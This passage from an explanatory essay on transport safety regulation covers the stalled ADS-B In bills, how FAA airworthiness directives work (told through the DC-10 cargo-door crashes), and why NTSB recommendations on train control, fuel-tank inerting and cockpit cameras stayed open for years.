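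CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families* (2026) notes that the NTSB had recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008. The NTSB repeated the recommendation after two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019. The FAA had not imposed the requirement, so after the Washington collision several senators tried to do so through legislation.

### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

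The Senate passed the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act unanimously in December 2025. The bill would require any aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well. The deadline would be December 2031, according to Plane & Pilot's *New ADS-B Mandate Set to Advance Though Senate Committee*. Military aircraft would lose their broad permission not to broadcast, although the FAA could still exempt sensitive government missions.

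In the House, Sam Graves, the Republican who chairs the transportation committee, objected that the requirement would burden general aviation, which is mostly private and small commercial flying. Homendy replied that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400. Airlines would pay more, and she put the price of a retrofit at about $50,000 per aircraft, with little time out of service. At that rate, the 298 Airbus A321s that American had already fitted with ADS-B In would have cost about $15 million to equip.

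Her figures weaken the objection, but they are for different products. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wants equipment built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, and does not consider portable devices an adequate substitute. A private pilot with an old aeroplane might pay a little or a lot, depending on which devices the final rules accept. Homendy also argued that no cost estimate can be compared with a human life, which she called "priceless". Her argument that the equipment is fairly cheap is better, because regulators cannot really treat lives as priceless when money spent on one safety measure is not available for another.

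In February 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 in favor of the ROTOR Act, but the bill failed because it was brought up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It would have passed if one member had switched from no to yes.

House leaders had their own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, which they said would address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. Two days after the vote, the Board's members and senior staff disputed this in a letter to the committees (Homendy, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the bill dealt with a few of the recommendations, that many of its main provisions fell short, and that they could not support it. They singled out the lack of a full requirement for ADS-B In. The NTSB also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations.

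This was an unusually direct use of the record. An investigation board cannot make anyone accept its recommendations, but it can stop politicians from claiming that they have. The committees met the Board's staff over the following weeks and rewrote the bill. The *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, issued in March 2026, said that the actions in the new text, once the departments had completed them, would address the Board's recommendations.

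The House then passed its own version, which gave the FAA more freedom to set the standards for ADS-B and the military more exemptions than the Senate bill did. Supporters of the Senate bill could object to giving the FAA more freedom because it had already had 18 years to act on the recommendation.

The Army's own investigation, made public in October 2026, strengthened their case. It blamed the collision on "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who led it, recommended that Army crews carry ADS-B receivers on all flights over dense urban areas and broadcast their positions around Washington and other major airports. His recommendations did not go as far as the Senate wanted, and he was not speaking for the Pentagon, but it was difficult for the House to argue that the Army could not accept a measure its own investigator had proposed.

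On November 17, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle. Amelia Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that civilian aircraft required to carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. The negotiators had not settled what to require of the military, so the part of the problem involving the Black Hawk was still unresolved.

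The FAA and the Army have acted without waiting for Congress. The FAA has restricted helicopter flights near the airport, and controllers there are no longer allowed to rely only on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026). The Army has been inspecting the ADS-B settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters.

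The Army had also planned to resume helicopter training flights near the airport in December 2026. Lawmakers and the NTSB objected that the new safety measures were not yet in place, and on November 30 the Army told Congress that it would wait. Ryan (2026), in *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, reports that the Army now hopes to start again in January, although the FAA says it has not yet received a formal request and will review safety when it does. The current Congress also ends in January, and lawmakers will have to start over in the next one if they have not passed a bill by then.

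## How do airworthiness directives make a lesson compulsory?

A general rule like the one the NTSB wants for ADS-B In can take many years. When the danger comes from one type of aircraft, engine or part, the FAA can use an airworthiness directive to make a repair, inspection or restriction compulsory within days.

### From a defect report to a binding order

The process usually starts when an airline, a mechanic or the manufacturer reports a fault. The manufacturer investigates and may publish a service bulletin, which advises operators how to inspect or change the product. A bulletin is not legally binding by itself, even if the manufacturer calls it mandatory.

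The FAA decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive under Title 14, Part 39 of the Code of Federal Regulations, online as eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002). It issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that other products of the same design probably have or will develop. A crack caused by the design of a wing would qualify, but one caused by a careless mechanic normally would not. A single event can be enough. In November 2025, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) covered every Boeing 717-200 after a link in the landing gear failed and one aircraft landed with its nose gear up.

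Directives normally start as proposals open to comment, like the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2025). If the danger is too urgent to wait for comments, the FAA can make the directive binding first and invite them afterwards, as it did in *Airworthiness Directives; Leonardo S.p.A. Helicopters* (2025).

A directive identifies the products it covers, the work required and the deadline, which may be a date or a number of flying hours. It often refers to the manufacturer's service bulletin for the technical details. The bulletin then becomes part of the directive, so airlines must follow advice they could previously have ignored. An operator who misses the deadline breaks the law on every subsequent flight, although the FAA can permit a flight to a repair base.

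Under Part 39, anyone may propose a different fix or deadline that provides an acceptable level of safety, but may use it only after the FAA approves it. A directive still applies if the owner modifies the aircraft. If the modification interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative.

The FAA issues roughly 300 airworthiness directives a year, judging by their sequential amendment numbers. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025), published on February 10, 2025, was amendment 39-22937. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026), published on January 2, 2026, was amendment 39-23214, a difference of 277 in just under 11 months. Many of these directives replace older ones, so the number of new hazards is smaller.

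### A duty attached to the aircraft

The last step is an entry in the aircraft's maintenance record. Under another FAA rule, 14 CFR 91.417, the owner must record the number of each directive that applies, how the owner complied with it, and when any repeat work is next due. A seller must hand these records over with the aircraft. A similar rule applies to airlines.

A directive still applies after people forget the reason for it, unlike ICI's custom of fitting slip-plates. The owner of a 30-year-old airliner may never have heard of the accident behind an inspection, and the mechanic may not have been born when it happened. But the record still shows when the next inspection is due, and the aircraft cannot legally fly past that date without it. For example, a 2017 FAA directive required repeated checks for cracks in the same part of the cabin floor of Airbus A321s, and it stayed in force for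 eight years before the FAA replaced it in August 2025.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* page explains that owners can sign up for emails about new directives for their type of aircraft. This is close to the red underline that Mellin and Bond wanted for design software, except that nobody may lawfully ignore a directive. The system still relies on people to do the required work and record it truthfully.

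### The DC-10's cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-body airliner, opened outwards, so the pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches in flight. An electric motor closed the four latches. A ramp worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins were supposed to jam, leaving the handle up and the vent open so that the aircraft could not build up pressure.

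Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970. On May 30, 1972, after three airlines had reported failures of the latch motors, McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin that recommended thicker wiring and presented the problem as a cause of flight delays. American Airlines had not changed the wiring on the DC-10 that flew as Flight 96 thirteen days later, and it had no legal duty to do so.

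The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes what happened. The motor got too little voltage to close the latches fully. A ramp worker in Detroit could not pull the handle down, so he forced it with his knee. The vent door sat slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door tore off. The cargo hold lost pressure at once while the cabin above was still pressurised, with no vents between the two. The cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables that ran through it.

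The pilots lost the rudder, much of their control over the aircraft's pitch and all control of the tail engine, but landed safely. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, though the FAA later wrote, incorrectly, that nobody was hurt. The cabin lounge over the hold had no passengers in it.

In tests, a force of about 120 pounds on the handle bent the mechanism enough to hide that the pins were not in place. On July 6, 1972, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock whose handle could not close unless the pins were fully in. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse.

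The head of the FAA, John Shaffer, replied the next day. He wrote that airlines were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the changes described in two service bulletins within 300 hours, but that complete venting might not be feasible. He did not mention a directive, though according to the FAA's own history of the case, its staff had drafted one. McDonnell Douglas proposed its own campaign of service bulletins instead, and the FAA agreed and never released the draft. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), Shaffer settled the matter personally with the president of the company's Douglas division.

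McDonnell Douglas gave no official explanation for opposing a directive. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggests the company may have wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. Shaffer told the magazine that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive.

Bulletin 52-37 called for a support plate to stop workers from forcing the DC-10's cargo door handle shut. McDonnell Douglas recorded that it had fitted the plate to a DC-10 it delivered to Turkish Airlines. French investigators later found that somebody had begun the job, roughly filing down one part, but had never installed the plate.

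*Engines and latch TC-JAV* (2008), a transcription of part of the French report, describes other faults in the door. The tips of the lock pins should have extended 6.35 millimetres past the flanges that held the latches, but they stopped 1.6 millimetres short. When investigators set up a similar door in the same way, they could push the handle shut with about 50 pounds of force. With the pins correctly adjusted, nobody could have pushed it shut, even without the plate. The warning light's switch was also misadjusted, so the light went out while the door was still unlocked.

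On March 3, 1974, a worker at Orly airport in Paris closed the door and noticed nothing unusual. Nobody looked through the small window for checking the pins. About ten minutes after takeoff the door came off, as it had on Flight 96. This time passengers were seated above the hold, so the floor carried more weight. The floor collapsed and cut the cables the pilots needed to control the aircraft's pitch. Flight 981 hit a forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

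The FAA telegraphed a directive to DC-10 operators four days after the crash. It made three existing bulletins compulsory, including 52-37. The FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1974) also gave operators 30 days to change the wiring of the warning system as two other bulletins recommended. One of these had been available since October 1972, 17 months earlier.

The order about the floor took longer. Ways of protecting the floor were still under study when Flight 981 crashed. In 1975 the FAA required stronger or better-vented floors on the DC-10 and on the wide-body aircraft of Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus.

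### Would a directive have saved Flight 981?

The French commission of inquiry found that the dangers were already evident after Flight 96 but "no efficacious corrective action had followed" (transcribed in *Conclusions TC-JAV*, 2008). It therefore recommended that regulators use directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, whatever the financial consequences.

The FAA is less certain, because the aircraft's records wrongly showed that the work had been done. A false entry can hide missed work just as easily under a directive as under a bulletin. An FAA directive also would not have directly bound a Turkish aircraft, although other countries usually adopt the directives of the manufacturer's home country.

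For these reasons, a directive might not have prevented the crash, but it would probably have made it less likely. The plate was supposed to be fitted at the factory, where the FAA did have authority, and a directive would have given its inspectors a reason to check the work. The commission also found that nobody had properly drawn the airlines' attention to the problem. Airlines would have known from a directive that people could die, which was harder to see from a bulletin with a number like 52-37 that looked much like any other.

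The case for an order about the floor is stronger, because vents would have helped no matter why the door opened, whether from a missing plate, a badly adjusted pin or an unforeseen fault. The NTSB believed that even partial venting might reduce the damage. But the FAA doubted in 1972 that full venting was practical, and even after 346 people had died, it took more than a year to require changes. So a directive issued in July 1972 might have covered only the door.

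A French-language history by the BEA, France's air accident investigation board, marks the fiftieth anniversary of the crash and compares it to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the FAA did issue an emergency directive after the first MAX crash. That directive changed the instructions in the pilots' flight manual but left the faulty software in place, so the fix it made compulsory was inadequate.

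### What a directive does not cover

Directives apply only to the products they name. ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, lists a new directive about pilots' seats that moved on their own. It keeps the requirements of a 2018 directive and adds part numbers that the FAA had left out. For about seven years, the 2018 directive did not require owners of seats with those numbers to inspect them.

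The same limit applied on a larger scale after Flight 981. The FAA changed its design standards so that crews could see whether a cargo door was locked, and so that an unlocked door would keep the cabin from reaching an unsafe pressure. But these standards covered only new types of airliner, and the directives covered only DC-10 doors. The FAA did not review the doors on other airliners already in service until 1989. In February of that year, a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers were swept out and killed. Three weeks later, a DC-9 cargo plane crashed in Texas after its door opened. The NTSB partly blamed the 747 accident on the slow response of Boeing and the FAA to a similar door opening in 1987.

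New designs can also bring an old hazard back in another form. Boeing designed the 767 after the Paris crash, yet in 2003 the FAA ordered new insulation blankets for it. The existing ones could block the airflow that protected the floor. The problem affected about 739 aircraft worldwide.

Directives also give little explanation. They state the hazard briefly, then specify which bulletin the mechanic must follow. An airline cannot lawfully drop an inspection just because nobody remembers the reason for it, so the missing explanation matters less than it did with ICI's open-sided buildings. It matters more to an engineer working on a different part or aircraft, who cannot learn much from an order to install a support plate.

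The French commission drew a broader lesson from Flight 981, warning that backup controls might be inadequate if they all ran where structural damage could disable them together. But the directives dealt with doors and floors. In 1989 another DC-10, United Airlines Flight 232, lost all three of its hydraulic systems.

Finally, a directive requires a regulator willing to issue one, so investigation boards still have to ask. In *Recommandations 2025* (2025), the BEA calls on France's aviation regulator to make another manufacturer's service bulletin compulsory. The bulletin recommends fitting small strips to the wings of Dynamic WT9 microlights that lack them.

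## Why do some NTSB recommendations stay open for decades?

The NTSB can ask for a change as often as it likes, but some of its recommendations have stayed open after the people who wrote them ended their careers. At the end of 2025, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations on which the NTSB considered their response unacceptable. The highway safety regulator had 62 of these, the FAA 60 and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) 38. Ryan (2026) reported that the Board rejected another 11 of the FAA's replies in September 2026, all about the Reagan National collision.

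Three long disputes over the Board's recommendations have gone differently. Railways finished installing the system it wanted 51 years after its first request. Airlines had to install a different system within about 20 years of the Board's request. The Board's request for cameras in airliner cockpits has gone unmet for 26 years.

### Trains that stop themselves

On August 20, 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The NTSB, then two years old, recommended automatic train control, which brakes a train when its crew fails to.

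The modern version is positive train control (PTC). A computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, warns the engineer about a stop or speed limit ahead, and applies the brakes if the engineer does nothing. In its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the NTSB listed four kinds of accident that PTC should prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

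Automatic braking was already an old idea in 1969. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroads, ordered 49 of them to install it on some of their passenger lines. But those devices relied on equipment along the track that most American lines never got.

The Board kept investigating and counting crashes that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented. By December 2017, those crashes had killed 298 people, injured 6,763 and caused nearly $385 million in property damage, according to KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*. The total leaves out accidents that the Board did not investigate, but it also rests on the assumption that PTC would have prevented every crash it was designed to prevent, and no real system is that reliable.

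The FRA agreed that train control would save lives but objected to the cost. In 2005 it wrote standards for the technology but did not require railroads to install it.

On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train engineer who had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died. Both chambers of Congress had already passed rail safety bills that dealt with train control, and they agreed on a final version within weeks. President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install PTC on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous gases.

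### Why PTC failed the cost test

A 1993 executive order requires federal regulators to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs, unless the law requires the rule. A White House office reviews the analysis. The Federal Railroad Administration had to estimate the costs and benefits of positive train control (PTC) even though Congress had already required it, and it published the estimates with the detailed PTC rule in January 2010.

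The estimates cover 20 years and use two discount rates, so a dollar spent or saved later counts for less than a dollar today.

| | Discounted at 7% a year | Discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to railroads | $9.5 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Safety benefits | $440 million | $674 million |
| Cost for each dollar of benefit | about $22 | about $20 |

The NTSB's own count of 298 deaths over 48 years, or about six a year, provides a rough check on the benefits. The Department of Transportation at the time valued each prevented death at about $6 million, so preventing these deaths was worth about $37 million a year. Property damage adds $8 million a year. Over 20 years, the total is about $480 million at the higher discount rate and $670 million at the lower one, not counting injuries.

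The FRA and the Board were considering much the same small number of deaths, so the FRA did not get its low figure by ignoring the Board's accidents. For PTC to pass the cost-benefit test on safety alone, the department would have had to value preventing each death at about $120 million.

The estimate had weaknesses. Supporters of PTC expected railroads to save money by running trains closer together, but the railroads disputed this and the FRA left such savings out of its main figures. An average based on past accidents can also understate the risk of a rare disaster. In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch that another crew had left in the wrong position. A tank car broke open and released chlorine, and nine people died. The same leak in the middle of a large city could have killed many more. Still, the benefits would have had to be about 20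 times larger to match the costs, and it is hard to close that gap by adjusting the assumptions.

Congress does not have to apply the test to its own laws. After Chatsworth, it decided that the country should pay for PTC, so the FRA had to write a rule that the agency could not have justified on its own.

The railroads missed the 2015 deadline. They needed radio frequencies, thousands of antennas, and equipment that would work on one another's tracks. Some warned that they would stop running trains if Congress did not change the law. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. In 2019 Jennifer Homendy, then a Board member, called for "no more extensions, no more excuses, and no more delays," METRO Magazine reported. On December 29, 2020, the FRA announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 miles of track where the law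 required it.

Preventable accidents had caused 29 deaths and more than 500 injuries since the 2008 law, according to a September 2018 NTSB statement that counted 22 such accidents and was reposted by Metroforensics (2018). NARP's *PTC by the Numbers*, a fact sheet from a passengers' group, lists four of the worst: derailments in the Bronx (four dead), Philadelphia (eight) and DuPont, Washington (three), and a collision that killed two Amtrak employees.

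### Nitrogen in the fuel tanks

A nearly empty fuel tank contains air and fuel vapour, which a spark can ignite. Engineers can try to remove every possible source of a spark, or they can stop the vapour from burning by replacing much of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen, which is called inerting.

In December 1963, lightning ignited a fuel tank on a Pan American Boeing 707 over Elkton, Maryland, and 81 people died. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated air crashes before the NTSB existed, suggested filling the space above the fuel with inert gas. The FAA flew a DC-9 with a liquid nitrogen inerting system in the early 1970s but did not require inerting on airliners. It concentrated on protecting tanks from lightning and electrical faults. More tanks exploded, including one on an Iranian Air Force 747 near Madrid in 1976, which killed 17 people, and one on a Philippine Airlines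 737 leaving its gate in Manila in 1990, which killed eight.

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, blew up off Long Island on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The centre fuel tank was almost empty, and air-conditioning units underneath had warmed it while the aircraft waited on the ground. That December the NTSB asked the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in tanks and suggested inerting as a long-term solution.

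Investigators never established with certainty what ignited the vapour, although they thought a short circuit was the most likely source. This uncertainty was a good argument for inerting. Nobody can prove that the many miles of wiring in an airliner will never produce a spark, but nitrogen would help whatever the source, much as floor vents would have on the DC-10.

The FAA first addressed ignition sources. Its 2001 rule, *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction*, required manufacturers to show that their tank designs ruled them out. Airlines had to adopt matching maintenance programmes by December 2004, but *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension* (2004) gave them four more years.

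The expected cost kept the FAA from ordering fuel-tank inerting. In 2001 an advisory committee, made up largely of industry representatives, estimated that it would cost roughly $10 billion to $20 billion, depending on the design, and concluded that none of the options was worth the cost. Earlier that year a fuel tank had exploded on a Thai Airways 737 parked in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant.

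A small group of FAA engineers kept working on the problem. Air is 21% oxygen. Designers of military systems aimed for about 9% in the fuel tank, because a combat aircraft may take a bullet through it. The FAA engineers found that about 12% was low enough for an airliner. They could reach it by passing compressed air, which the engines already supplied, through bundles of hollow fibres that let oxygen escape faster than nitrogen. The equipment was much lighter and simpler than the systems the committee had costed. In 2003 the engineers tested it in flight on a 747 and an Airbus A320.

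In November 2005, the FAA proposed a rule that it estimated would cost $808 million over 49 years, including $313 million for retrofits. It estimated the loss from one large airliner exploding in flight at $1.2 billion, so preventing a single explosion would cover the rule's cost.

Airlines still objected. In *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008), a presentation to the White House official in charge of reviewing rules, the Air Transport Association wrote that it shared the FAA's goal but "cannot support this proposal as written."

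The FAA issued the final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*, in July 2008. Airlines had to retrofit half of their affected aircraft by 2014 and the rest by 2017, with an extra year if they agreed to cool parked aircraft with ground equipment. The rule limited how flammable a tank could be but let manufacturers choose the technology.

The FAA also used the cost test more flexibly than the FRA had. GAO, the audit office that reports to Congress on major rules, noted the FAA's argument that an average can mislead when the events are as rare as fuel tank explosions. A system might be expected to prevent an average of one and a half explosions, but it will actually prevent none, or one, or three, and a regulator may reasonably accept a higher cost to avoid the worst of these outcomes. This reasoning can justify a rule whose costs are fairly close to its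 average benefits, but it would not have justified PTC.

### Cameras in the cockpit

On October 31, 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the relief first officer quietly repeating "I rely on God", and the flight data recorder showed that somebody had cut off the fuel to both engines. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash. Egyptian officials rejected this and accused the Board of selecting facts to fit a theory, according to The Air Current's history of the dispute over cockpit cameras.

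In April 2000, while that investigation was still under way, the NTSB's chair, Jim Hall, asked the FAA to require crash-protected cameras in airliner cockpits. His letter cited five crashes, including Flight 990, in which video would have helped investigators. Recommendation A-00-30 covered aircraft already in service, with a deadline of January 1, 2005, and A-00-31 covered new aircraft.

The FAA passed the question of cockpit cameras to an industry technical committee. The NTSB objected that a referral was not an answer, and the FAA did not reply. In December 2001, the committee reported that cameras were feasible but that the FAA should settle privacy and security issues first. At an NTSB hearing in 2004, an FAA official admitted that the agency had not begun the eight-step process needed to carry out the recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *Safety Board Urges Deployment Of Cockpit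 Image Recorders*.

Pilots' unions were the main opponents. At the hearing, the Air Line Pilots Association argued that flight data recorders give more objective evidence and that a vivid picture can lead investigators to stop looking for other causes. It also feared that recordings would leak. Television stations had broadcast the voices of a Delta crew chatting before a 1988 crash. Congress then restricted the release of such recordings, but in 2000 an American programme broadcast one from a crash in Colombia, where the restriction did not apply. Employers and prosecutors could also use recordings against pilots.

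In 2005 the FAA told the Board that it had seen no compelling evidence for cameras, and it repeated this for the next 15 years. It did not mention privacy in its letters until June 2020, although the dispute had always been mainly about privacy. A more candid reply in 2005 might have directed attention to the problem that had to be solved, which was how to protect recordings legally.

The Board replaced its two recommendations with A-15-7 and A-15-8 in January 2015, after technical standards for the cameras appeared. In 2023, a House bill would have required both voice and video recorders that kept 25 hours of data, but the video requirement disappeared within weeks. The voice requirement became law in 2024, and the FAA implemented it for new aircraft in early 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) reported.

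The FAA had meanwhile set up another committee, whose three chairs came from the FAA, the main airlines' association and the Air Line Pilots Association. In its *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), the committee accepted that cockpit video could be valuable but opposed requiring it on airliners. It pointed to more leaked voice recordings, including one from the Germanwings crash of 2015, and to the limits of American law once an aircraft lands abroad. It also said that video can mislead. For example, a camera may show a pilot's foot and a rudder pedal moving together, but not which is pushing the other.

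The committee's argument about cost is less convincing. It estimated that a cockpit might need five or six cameras with their own power supply, and noted that the price is unknown because nobody makes a recorder certified to the FAA's standard. But manufacturers have little reason to develop one until airlines have to buy it. The committee suggested instead recording what appears on the pilots' screens and which switches they operate. This would answer some of the Board's questions without filming anyone.

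Air India Flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people. Indian investigators reported that both fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after takeoff. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The aircraft recorded the position of the switches, but a camera might also have shown whose hand, if anyone's, had moved them.

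No major aviation authority requires cockpit cameras on airliners. In 2025, the NTSB closed six other recommendations to the FAA after judging the agency's response unacceptable, but it left open A-15-7 and A-15-8, which call for the cameras. The FAA's own advisers now oppose both.

Nobody can count the deaths caused by this delay, because a camera saves lives only when people use what it recorded in one crash to avoid later ones. One good example involves certain Robinson helicopters that broke up in flight. Investigators had argued for decades over whether the pilots or the aircraft's design caused the breakups. In 2025 Australian investigators used cockpit video from an R66 to show that both had contributed, and Robinson changed the design and began revising its advice to pilots.

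Robinson fits cameras to all its light helicopters, although no regulator made it do so. The Air Current observes that most pilots of small aircraft have no union, so manufacturers met little resistance. This suggests that opposition has done more than technology to keep cameras out of airliners, although helicopter cameras do not have to meet the same crash-survival standards. The FAA's committee recommended cameras for charter and air tour helicopters in the same report in which it opposed them for airliners.

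### When refusal was reasonable

None of these recommendations was binding, but that alone cannot explain why positive train control (PTC) took 51 years and fuel-tank inerting about 20. The FAA changed its mind about inerting when its engineers found a cheap way to do it. The FRA had no similar chance to cut the cost of PTC, because the system had to cover tens of thousands of miles of track.

Regulators also had a reasonable case for saying no. PTC-preventable crashes were killing about six people a year, while collisions at American level crossings were killing hundreds. Ten billion dollars would have rebuilt many crossings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody was offering to spend the railroads' money on crossings if the FRA dropped PTC. But a regulator that adopts every recommendation will sometimes require a lot of spending for very little safety, when the same money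 could have protected more people elsewhere.

The Board does not have to make such choices. *NTSB must speak quantitative data to FAA*, an opinion piece from the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, criticizes the NTSB for not estimating the costs and benefits of its recommendations, which leaves the FAA to justify them to the White House. It argues that more recommendations would be adopted if the Board supplied some figures. This seems fair, though the Board would have to be careful not to start asking only for what it thought the FAA could afford.

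Waiting can also lead to a better solution. If the FAA had ordered inerting in 1998, airlines might have bought equipment that was heavier, less reliable and many times more expensive. But the FAA's engineers, not the delay itself, made inerting cheaper, and they did so after industry's advisers had recommended against every available system. A regulator that refuses a recommendation because of its cost has a much better excuse if it is also paying for research into a cheaper version.

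Early cost estimates deserve some suspicion in any case. The estimate for inerting was more than ten times too high, while the one for PTC was probably too low. By industry estimates, the railroads had spent about $15 billion on PTC by 2020, mostly on installation, whereas more than half of the FRA's total at the 7% discount rate was for maintenance.

### Should a board be able to give orders?

An obvious remedy is to let the NTSB compel action. It knows the accident better than anyone, yet a regulator can refuse its requests indefinitely with little consequence. The regulator need only reply that there is no compelling evidence, and it can give the same reply each time. With the power to give orders, the board could have required the DC-10's floor vents in 1972, and people on Turkish Airlines Flight 981 might have lived.

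A board that issued orders, however, would have to estimate costs, consult the industry and defend its orders in court, as regulators do, and would probably become slower. Airlines and manufacturers would treat each investigation as the first stage of a lawsuit over an expensive order, and their engineers would be less forthcoming in the working groups. Eventually the board would also have to investigate an accident that one of its own orders had helped to cause, which is the kind of conflict of interest Congress tried to end in 1974.

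Making a safety measure mandatory doesn't guarantee that it happens quickly. Congress has more power than any board could have, yet its order to install positive train control (PTC) took 12 years to carry out. Some of that delay was stalling, but railroads also could not install equipment that suppliers had not finished developing.

A more modest reform would force the regulator to decide. If a recommendation stayed open for, say, five years, the FAA or FRA would have to publish a full estimate of its costs and benefits or start writing a rule. It would have to repeat the estimate every few years in case the technology had become cheaper. The regulator could still refuse, and the Board would stay out of rule-making. But an agency could not claim for 15 years that nobody had given it compelling evidence, and a pilots' union or an airline would have to argue over actual numbers. The main drawback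 is the workload, because with nearly 200 unacceptable responses outstanding, regulators would need more economists or the reform would have to cover only the most serious cases.

### What the open files achieved

Open recommendations have helped most on the railways. After the Chatsworth crash, Congress did not have to wait for an investigation to learn what might have stopped the train, because the Board had been describing it since 1969. The Board also had a long list of similar crashes, which made it hard to dismiss this one as a freak event. Congress passed the law in less than five weeks. But the Board's recommendations and crash records had little effect on the FRA during the previous 39 years, and Congress might not have finished the bill that autumn without the 25 deaths in Los Angeles.

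The recommendations' influence on fuel tank safety is harder to judge. The suggestion made after the 1963 Elkton crash led to some research but did not protect TWA Flight 800. After 1996 the Board pressed much harder, which probably helped the FAA's engineers keep their project going when the advisory committee rejected inerting. But 230 deaths on one aircraft would have attracted attention and money even without a formal recommendation. The recommendations most clearly helped by keeping flammable vapour on the agenda when the FAA preferred to deal with sparks.

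The record on cockpit cameras has mostly documented the disagreement. It has been useful in one respect, because anyone can read the letters and see that the FAA kept giving the same answer for different reasons.

Canada's experience raises the question of when a board should stop pursuing a recommendation. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111 off Nova Scotia, killing 229 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended cockpit cameras in 2003 and, like the NTSB, assessed each reply. Its *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026) shows that the Canadian regulator promised in 2003 to require cameras, then decided to wait for other countries, and in 2013 announced that it would send no more updates. The board closed the file in March 2026, writing that further progress was unlikely and that the remaining risk was low, because investigators have other recordings to work from.

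Closing a hopeless request is defensible because it frees staff for other work, but the rating the board gave is harder to defend. In 2012 the board had rated the response "Unsatisfactory", even though technical standards for cameras already existed. In 2026 it changed the rating to "Satisfactory in Part", largely because of those standards and better legal protection for recordings, although regulators had still not required cameras in any airliner. The NTSB's equivalent label, "Closed—Unacceptable Action", would have been more accurate for anyone who consults the file after the next unexplained crash.

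## Do outside bodies hold lessons better than companies do?

Nobody has compared accidents at firms with and without an outside body, because almost every dangerous industry in a rich country has at least a regulator. The available evidence is piecemeal and comes from studies of how quickly firms forget, boards' counts of what happened to their recommendations, and accidents that happened again after a board had explained how to prevent them.

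### How fast firms forget

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, asked whether American coal mines became safer after someone died in them. He used federal records from 1983 to 2006, which covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines.

In the two years after a fatal accident at one of the mines, the chance of another there fell by about 85%, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety*, a summary from Madsen's university. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the risk of a fatal one by 7% for a year and had no effect after that.

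Madsen could not establish why lessons faded at the mines, but he pointed out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people working at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later. Mines probably keep more of them, because turnover tends to be concentrated in the same few jobs.

A fatal accident also lowered the risk at other American mines by 2.5 to 3%. This would prevent more accidents than the 85% reduction at a single mine, because it applied to the whole country. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent roughly one a year for as long as it lasted. By Madsen's estimate, a single mine would have a fatal accident only once in 250 years without the 85% reduction, so over two years that reduction would prevent less than a hundredth of an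 accident.

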